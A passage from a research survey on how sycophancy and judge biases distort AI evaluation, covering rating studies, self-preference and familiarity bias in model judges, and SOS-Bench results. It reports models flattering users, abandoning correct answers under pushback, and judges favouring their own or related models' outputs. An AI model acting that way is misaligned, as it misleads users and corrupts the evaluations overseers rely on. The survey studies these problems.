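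*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training, for one form of sycophancy: dropping a stated answer when the user objects. This behaviour was largely absent from base models, which have only learned to predict text, and present in every version with further training. The further training includes imitating example answers as well as preference optimisation, so the result doesn't prove that preference labels are the cause.

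### How people rate flattering answers

Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers judged replies to other people, but in later experiments, people rated replies about themselves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

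Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were with the approving version, on a seven-point scale.

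| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

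People therefore gave higher ratings to the replies that left them more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. Each participant saw only one version, so these are not pairwise comparisons, but the ratings can be roughly converted into one. Judging by the confidence interval for the live chat, the gap in quality ratings is about a third of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen rating of the approving chatbot would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other about 59% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 64 Elo points.

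The live chat experiment provides weaker evidence than the other two that people prefer worse answers. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. Some of those users had probably done nothing wrong and were right to give the chatbot a low rating. The experiments also had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings therefore combines higher ratings for approval with lower ratings for criticism.

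Two other studies from 2026 help separate these by including a model with its default behaviour. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. One version put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

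On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the default on any of these. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails was about the same for all four. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's manner as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement.

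In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that extra flattery slightly reduced approval. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, about matters such as investments and charitable giving, after saying which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers randomly gave the participant no chatbot, an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These differences are tiny, but if people simply liked flattery, we would expect them to rate the more sycophantic chatbot higher.

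The effect on decisions was also milder than most experts had expected. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet its users ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version removed most of this convergence but did not push people further apart. Even one-sided advice apparently contained enough facts and counterarguments to be useful, at least for these decisions. Someone who asks whether to apologise to a sister may get less new information and more reassurance, which could explain why Cheng and colleagues found harm.

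The ratings from the three studies are consistent if people dislike disagreement but gain little from more flattery than models already offer. If so, a model trained to disagree more often would lose votes to ordinary models even if its answers were more accurate, and a model trained to flatter more than usual would win few extra votes. The GPT-4o trial does not clearly contradict this explanation, since the update changed several things at once.

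Replacing human judges with model judges would probably increase the reward for flattery, since the model judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment chose sycophantic rewrites far more often than people did.

### Praise, agreement and reluctance to correct

Praise is the easiest form of flattery to measure, because a program could count phrases such as "What a great question." A tone label like the one LMArena tested would also pick up some of them. The other two forms may not be detectable from the text of the reply. Suppose a user writes, "My old passport photo is three years old, so I can use it again, right?" and the model replies, "Yes, that's fine." If the rules allow it, the reply is correct and helpful. If they require a recent photo, the same reply, with the same length and tone, fails to correct a mistake that may make the user miss a trip.

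A model's tendency to agree with users also becomes visible only when the user's opinion changes. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asked Claude 2 to comment on an argument about why the sun looks white from space. Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument when the user said "I really like the argument", but said it rested "on a flawed premise" when the user disliked it. Each comment reads like an ordinary assessment on its own, so a voter who saw only one would have no reason to suspect flattery.

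A model can flatter a user by contradicting them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". A covariate that measured agreement with the user's literal statement would record this reply as disagreement.

Adjusting for enthusiasm or warmth would leave most of the effect of agreement in the ranking. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only 0.46 on excitement. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make amends.

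Different forms of sycophancy can also be hard to tell apart from the answer alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed types across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time, although the three were perfectly separable by the model's internal activity.

### Separate tests for flattery

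None of the public rankings discussed so far lists flattery among its adjustments. An arena could ask a model to label how closely each answer matches the user's views, as Sharma and colleagues did, and add the label to its regression. But many prompts contain no view, and when they do, the user is often right, so penalising all agreement would lower the score of a model that correctly confirms what a user thinks. The nuisance variable is agreement that the facts don't justify, and adjusting for it would require knowing the facts, as would adjusting for excess confidence.

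Researchers can instead measure flattery outside the preference vote, by keeping the question the same and changing what the user says about it. This resembles a counterfactual pair, except that the researcher edits the prompt instead of the answer. If a model praises a poem more when the user claims to like it, the poem can't explain the extra praise. In many of these tests, the evaluator doesn't need to know how good the work is.

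Naveed and Fain ran tests of this kind on their four versions, using two existing collections, SycophancyEval and ELEPHANT, and a set of factual questions called TruthfulQA. Three of the results correspond roughly to praise, agreement and reluctance to correct:

| Test | Accuracy first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback more positive after the user says "I really like" the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
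| Tells both sides of the same conflict that they are not in the wrong | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Answers still correct after repeated objections from the user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

In the first row, 50% would mean that the user's remark made no difference. The default version was already as flattering as the sycophantic ones on this test, but it kept far more of its correct answers than the strongly sycophantic version did. A single sycophancy score would hide this difference. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions without any pressure from the user, so an ordinary knowledge test would not have revealed the problem.

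Evaluators can run these tests on many models at little cost. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 models the same 60 messages, two for each of their 30 decisions, with the user leaning a different way in each. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. Evaluators could publish such results next to a preference ranking to show whether a popular model is also unusually agreeable. Developers can also require acceptable results before releasing a model, as OpenAI said it would.

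Separate tests have their own weaknesses. Naveed and Fain used GPT-4o to judge which feedback was more positive, and a model judge may miss subtle praise. In their test with repeated objections, the user always argued for a wrong or alternative answer, so a model that never changed its mind would score very well. An evaluator should add cases where the user correctly objects to the model's first answer, to check that the model can tell a good correction from social pressure.

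## Judges that prefer familiar writing

A model judge may favour an answer because it resembles what the judge would have written. Researchers use the term self-preference for a judge's tendency to favour text from itself or its model family more than quality warrants. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right, so a win rate alone can't separate good judgement from bias.

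### Early evidence from news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then each compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. In one test, the model chose the better summary. In another, it tried to identify the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

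The study had no human ratings of quality, but it did include a partial check on whether judges favoured their own text. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compare the same two summaries, one written by each. If GPT-4 is 70% confident that its own is better, GPT-3.5 should be only 30% confident in its own, provided both apply the same standard. For every pair of judges, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so either at least one judge favoured its own text or the two applied different standards.

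After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes self-preference but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove it.

### The same answer before different judges

One way to account for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. Their main measure is:

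self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias: it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt barely changed the average bias, which was then 1.26 places.

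Measuring bias by win rates would have led to different conclusions. Qwen 3.8 27B overrated its own answers even though it ranked them above only 18.8% of competitors, because the other judges ranked them even lower. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, which was mostly justified, since the other judges placed them second on average. Answers already in second place can rise only one place, so Opus's bias of 0.97 places was almost the largest possible and should not count as evidence that Opus is fairer than Sol.

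The average of 1.22 places slightly overstates the bias. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased. This effect probably accounts for about an eighth of the average.

A larger uncertainty is that a judge may make the same mistakes when grading its own answer as it made when writing it. If a model has learned a wrong dose, it may recommend that dose and later mark the answer as accurate. Such a judge is unreliable because of what it learned, not because of how the answer is written. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians' rankings, so they could not yet say how often the judge or the other seven were right.

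### Gold labels and a second baseline

Another approach is to get an independent verdict, often called a gold label, on which answer is better. Answer keys provide this for maths and coding questions. For open-ended questions, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the quality baseline. These models were not judging their own answers, but they may have other biases, such as preferring a certain tone.

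Even with perfect gold labels, a judge's errors can look like self-preference. A judge that answered a maths question wrongly and must now compare its answer with a correct one may pick its own because the question is hard for it. If it guessed at random, it would pick its own wrong answer half the time without any self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore repeated four earlier studies with an extra comparison. They replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question, and kept the winning answer in place:

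self-preference = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks the other model's losing answer)

The table shows some of their results. The fourth column is the third minus the fifth.

| Judge and task | Questions | Picks its own losing answer | Picks another model's losing answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension | 2,146 | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
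| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 2,259 | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 873 | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, the new baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The earlier measure counted every vote for the judge's own losing answer, including guesses that happened to favor it, which makes the 89.6% figure less striking. Several of the remaining effects are large, especially for bigger models. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce them.

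The baseline matches answers on whether they lost, but not on how bad they were. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether this mattered by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and found similar but noisier results. That check also makes shared mistakes a less likely explanation for the preference that remains after subtracting the baseline. But if some of the substitutes came from the judge's own model family, the subtraction would also remove any preference for that family.

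The GPT-4 row comes from their repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' study and appears to reverse its conclusion. But GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, supplied the gold labels for those summaries. If GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's writing, the GPT-4 summaries it still marked as losers would have been unusually poor, and rejecting them would have been reasonable. Human labels would settle whether this explains the reversal.

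### Predictable text, whoever wrote it

A judge may not need to recognise its own text in order to favour it. Language models work by assigning a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token), and a model's own writing consists mostly of words it finds likely. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a particular model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the words)

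Suppose a judge reads "Bring two photographs" and gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the judge were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If "Bring twin portraits" gets probabilities of 1/2, 1/16 and 1/16, its perplexity is 8. The advice is much the same, but the second wording is less familiar to this judge.

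Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes. They first measured self-preference by comparing GPT-4's judgments with those votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other answer. This 52-point gap probably overstates the bias, because people had chosen GPT-4's answer in 88% of these decisive pairs, and a judge that had only learned which model was usually better would also agree with people less often when they preferred the other answer.

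The researchers then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they could not obtain those models' probabilities. Most of the six open models they tested preferred the lower-perplexity answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. Newer Llama models showed the same pattern. For most judges, the preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Self-preference may therefore be largely a special case of a broader preference for familiar writing.

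Predictable text can also be better, since a clear, correct sentence often has lower perplexity than a garbled one. Perplexity is therefore partly a mediator. The comparison with human votes shows that these judges responded to perplexity more than people did, but human votes are also an imperfect measure of quality.

### Other models from the same family

If judges prefer familiar writing, they should also favour text by other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested this with four families of open models on 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers.

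The obvious calculation compares how often a judge supports its own family with how often it supports the others. This confuses bias with strength. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support that a family's answers received from their own family's judge with the support the same answers received from the other three judges:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference (points) | Result of the obvious calculation (points) |
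|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi were equally biased, but the obvious calculation made Qwen look the most biased and Yi look neutral, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The average difference was 6.7 percentage points, which would give one of two equally good models a lead of about 47 rating points.

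The judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the responses changed, and the researchers counted these pairs as ties. On the remaining pairs, the family preference was 21 points. Some judges contributed more verdicts to this subset than others, so 21 points is not a corrected estimate. Still, order effects probably lower the measured preference.

Awuni and colleagues also added perplexity as a covariate to a regression. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to it, with an average perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families. Including this difference reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In rating points, the family advantage fell from 52 to 20, which was still statistically significant. By contrast, for the 248 pairs with human verdicts on quality, adding those verdicts barely changed the coefficient (0.370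 before and 0.382 after).

Something other than familiarity, such as shared training data, could make a related model's answer both more predictable and more appealing, so the 61% does not measure how much of the bias familiarity causes. The researchers also calculated perplexity from only the first 400 characters of each answer. The covariate is a practical remedy only when the evaluator can obtain the judge's probabilities, and it may remove credit for clear writing along with the bias.

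### Judges that read images

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in models that judge image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, then scored all the captions both with and without human captions for reference, producing about 1.3 million scores. After the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, all twelve judges still favoured their own captions.

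In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described stacked wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most of the other judges scored this caption below their average, but Gemini gave it full marks.

Some models also favoured related models. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to two later LLaVA models that had reused parts of its training, and models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other although different companies make them, so the company name isn't enough to tell which models are alike.

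The adjusted scores are in standard deviations among the twelve judges, so a small difference in raw scores can look large if the judges nearly agree. These results are therefore better evidence of how common the preference is than of how much it would change a ranking. The judges also scored captions one at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that self-preference on an instruction-following test was significantly stronger in pairwise comparisons than when judges scored each answer alone or checked it against a list of criteria.

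### Answers in different languages

Language offers a way to test how much perplexity explains, since models find text in some languages much less predictable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one of them in English and the other in another language. The prompt told them to ignore the language. The preference for English is:

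accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

Most judges favoured the English answer over the one in the other language when the question was in English. Their preferences differed when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, still nearly always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge, nearly always favoured the answer in the language of the question.

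Zhou and colleagues measured the perplexity of each answer. A bare exam answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it as a full sentence, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even when two answers had the same perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

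The researchers compared a regression on perplexity alone with one that also included the language. For M-Prometheus, adding the language improved the fit most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and only slightly for Chinese. Controlling for perplexity would therefore leave much of a Yoruba answer's disadvantage in place. Some of this remaining disadvantage may be measurement error, because GPT-4.1's rewrites could be imperfect and because models split words into different numbers of tokens in different languages, which makes perplexity hard to compare across languages.

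This bias matters most when models answer in different languages, such as when one replies to a Yoruba question in English. Comparing answers in the same language doesn't fully solve the problem, because judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance.

### Hiding the author and naming the author

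Most evaluations hide which model wrote each answer. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the models' names on 200 questions, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias, presumably because the judges respond to the text itself.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a much stronger effect of labels. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prepared sentences. The models then scored the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models wrote no text themselves, the judges could not favour their own wording.

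Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than the others. The researchers used a regression to adjust for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The average self-preference was 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With those two judges included, the same regression gave 0.18 points, but a version that let the effect vary by judge showed no significant self-preference.

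Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of who had actually made the selection. Six judges both raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the "other" label. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

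These results are compatible with the medical ones because Chae and colleagues told each judge that the work was its own, while the medical judges saw only model names, which they may not have connected with themselves. Names also carry reputations, and if all the judges rank a well-known model higher once they see its name, their rankings become more alike and measured self-preference falls. Evaluators should hide authorship mainly to avoid adding a second bias. They should take particular care when a model reviews its own drafts, because the set-up may reveal that the text is its own.

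Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled result counts against the familiarity explanation. A simple classifier could identify each model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so judges should have found their own selections familiar. However, every selection used sentences from the same list. If judges favour predictable wording, the shared list removed most of what they would respond to, so the result is what we would expect if the familiarity explanation were correct. Familiarity isn't the only cause, though, because labels changed the scores of identical selections.

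### Judges from other families, and panels

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to either model being compared. This removes direct self-preference but not preferences shared by models from different companies, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which favor each other's captions. It also becomes impractical on a leaderboard that includes models from every major company.

Using a panel of judges from different model families reduces the influence of any one family. Pombal and colleagues had judges from five families decide by majority vote whether responses followed instructions that a program could check, such as "no commas". The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though still some. Including accurate judges helped more than including many families.

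Koyama and colleagues combined five image judges, with weights fitted to human ratings. InternVL2.5, the most biased judge, scored its own captions 3.03 standard deviations above what the adjustment predicted, while the panel scored them only 0.34 above. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the panel agreed with people slightly more on one dataset (56.4 versus 56.1) and less on another (59.0 versus 61.5). The researchers reported this combination because it had the least self-preference of those they tried, so a new test would probably show a somewhat smaller reduction in self-preference.

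The choice of judges on a panel also affects results. If a related judge gave a 6.7-point advantage, as in Awuni and colleagues' study, a model related to one judge on a three-model panel like Artificial Analysis's would gain about 2.2 points, or roughly 16 rating points, against a model related to none. In the same study, replacing a panel of all four families with one in which one judge was related to one of the two contestants changed 18.5% of outcomes. Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how results change with the panel.

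A panel of model judges cannot cancel a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model judges' ratings of behaviour with people's ratings of the same samples. The judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If every judge finds the typical style of an AI model familiar, the panel will favour that style unanimously, and their agreement may look like reliability.

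### Do people prefer the assistant they know?

Someone who uses the same assistant every day may come to prefer its headings, its tone or the way it opens an answer. No published study appears to have tested whether this affects arena votes. Wataoka and colleagues showed only that people's votes depended less on perplexity than some LLM judges' verdicts did, and text that is predictable to a language model isn't necessarily familiar to a person.

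Data from longer conversations at most suggest that judges prefer familiar writing. SEAL Showdown's indicator for the model already in use could capture both familiarity and that model's other advantages in its own conversation. A closer test would use Scale AI's records of which model each person usually picks to check whether regular users of a model vote for it more often in new, anonymous comparisons.

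People choose an assistant partly for its style, so a preference for answers from the one they normally use could reflect either habit or taste. To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use one of two assistants for a month, then have everyone compare unlabelled answers from both. If each group favoured the assistant it had been using, familiarity would be the likely cause.

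## What gains from alignment training show when a model is the judge

The preferences of model judges also affect claims about training. A typical paper on preference optimisation trains a model with a new method, has a model judge compare its answers with a baseline's, and reports that its win rate rose. The paper may then call the model better aligned, meaning more helpful, honest and harmless, although the win rate only measures how often the judge preferred the model's answers.

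In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) listed 19 papers on training methods and datasets. Only one of the nine from 2022 and 2023 relied entirely on model judges in its main text, compared with seven of the ten from 2024. Papers of this kind claimed better reasoning, more accurate answers and less harm.

Feuer and colleagues tested such claims on Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark with a model judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how its designers used language models to select 500 challenging prompts from crowdsourced data. In the original set-up, GPT-4 Turbo writes its own answer to a prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4, in both orders. It gives one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse, and a strong preference counts as three wins. The final score is a win rate against the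 older GPT-4, which scores 50 by definition.

### Five criteria and one overall verdict

Feuer and colleagues changed the prompt so that the judge rated each pair on five criteria before giving its overall verdict. They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. These are the averages for four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

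| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They concluded that judges, without being told to, give some criteria far more weight than others and put style ahead of correctness or safety.

In the judge's prompt, "style" meant varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone rather than markdown, and the judge had to penalize "unnecessary or long lists". An answer full of bullet points should therefore have scored badly, so the 0.999 is not evidence that judges reward formatting.

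The correlation could also come from a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every specific rating. The same judge gave all six ratings in one reply, so a good overall impression of an answer could easily have raised its style score, because style is vague and hard to check. The style score would then be a result of the overall impression rather than its cause. In an appendix to the paper, GPT-4o's ratings for correctness, completeness and style mostly moved together across 12,000 judgements, as if they measured one underlying quality. This is consistent with a halo effect, but the ratings would also move together if good answers tend to be good in all three respects.

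The correlation is also less impressive than it looks because it compares averages for whole models. Suppose a style rating and an overall verdict both reflect the model's general standing, which has a variance of 1 across models, plus independent noise with a variance of 4. For single answers, the correlation is:

1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the variance of the noise to 4/500, or 0.008, and the correlation between the averages becomes:

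1 / (1 + 0.008) = 0.99

The models in the study also ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model that can barely hold a conversation, to versions of GPT-4. Almost any measure of quality would rank models that differ this much in a similar order.

In a follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked at individual verdicts. The five criteria explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, 55% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and only about 10% to 13% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's without reasoning. After the researchers converted the verdicts into leaderboard scores, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation, so the near-perfect fit comes largely from aggregation.

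The follow-up also tested the halo explanation by asking the judge to rate each criterion separately. The scores changed considerably, but the order of the models stayed the same. Asking for all the ratings at once therefore does not fully explain the high correlations. A halo effect remains possible, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time and may form the same impression. A better test would use answers in which style and correctness vary independently, such as well-written wrong answers and clumsy correct ones.

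### Sarcasm, brevity and a wrong fact

Feuer and colleagues also edited their highest-scoring model's answers and measured how much its score fell. This test avoids the halo problem because it uses only the overall verdict. The researchers inserted factual errors themselves and used GPT-4o-mini to make the other changes. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to save money.

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
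|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Rude and sarcastic | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 with the factual errors, 15 with the short answers and less than 2 with the sarcastic ones.

These changes were not equally severe. In the paper's sample answer, a long plan for building a chatbot, the factual error is a single instruction not to normalise the data. A reader could take it for a typo, and the rest of the plan is still useful. The sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line, because GPT-4o-mini was told to "try to annoy the reader". Many people would reject that answer too, but the study did not ask any. Judges do better when errors are central to the answer. In the EMBER test, where one of the two answers was plainly wrong, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93% of the time.

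The short versions also lost substance, because the instruction was to remove "helpful tips" and code comments as well as flourishes. Some of the 63% is therefore a reasonable penalty for missing information.

Repetitive vocabulary directly violates the prompt's definition of good style, yet it caused the smallest loss, only 8%. If style in that sense had driven the verdicts, the loss should have been larger, although the sample rewrite is mild. This result fits the halo explanation better than the claim that judges put style first.

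*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard for such experiments. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and should change its verdict when even a small edit alters that quality. Feuer and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o-mini did poorly on the second requirement, at least for single errors in long answers. The results are weaker evidence about the first requirement, because rudeness and missing detail make an answer less helpful.

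### What SOS-Bench showed about training

As an alternative to model judges, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. They used three groups of tests to represent the three parts of alignment:

| Part of alignment | What the tests measure | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | World knowledge, including maths, coding and reasoning | 22,550 |
| Helpful | Following instructions | 740 |
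| Harmless | Safety, including toxicity, stereotypes and harmful requests | 129,090 |

They first looked at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The size of the training set was the best predictor of all three SOS-Bench scores, but not of the Arena-Hard score. They also reported that broad training data beat specialised data even in the specialised subject, but the evidence for this is mixed. A model trained on 860,000 maths examples scored 13.0% in maths, while the two models trained on millions of general examples scored 13.8% and 10.7%.

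The table shows the scores of three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used training method. Each version is labelled with the name of its fine-tuning dataset.

| Model | World knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
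| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Tulu and Magpie both gained about 1.15 in log-odds on Arena-Hard, or roughly 200 rating points. World knowledge scores fell slightly but clearly in all three models. None of the changes in instruction following is distinguishable from chance, because each score has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. Safety improved clearly for Magpie, which also gained the most Arena-Hard points, so at least one large gain in the judge's ratings came with a real improvement on another measure.

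Feuer and colleagues compared DPO with four other preference optimisation methods on the UltraChat model. The methods that scored highest on Arena-Hard generally scored lowest on world knowledge and instruction following. IPO had the best Arena-Hard score (15.7) and the worst scores on the other two. With five methods and one starting model, this evidence is only suggestive. The paper also reports inconsistent scores for the UltraChat model. This second comparison gives its Arena-Hard score before preference optimisation as 4.4 instead of 9.2, and its safety score after DPO as 46.8 instead of 48.5. The lower safety score would turn a small improvement in safety into a small decline.

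The Arena-Hard gains may be large partly because the judge was similar to the model that chose the preferred answers in the training data. Every DPO run used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The models were trained to produce answers that GPT-4 prefers, so a similar judge would probably favor them, whether for their substance or their style.

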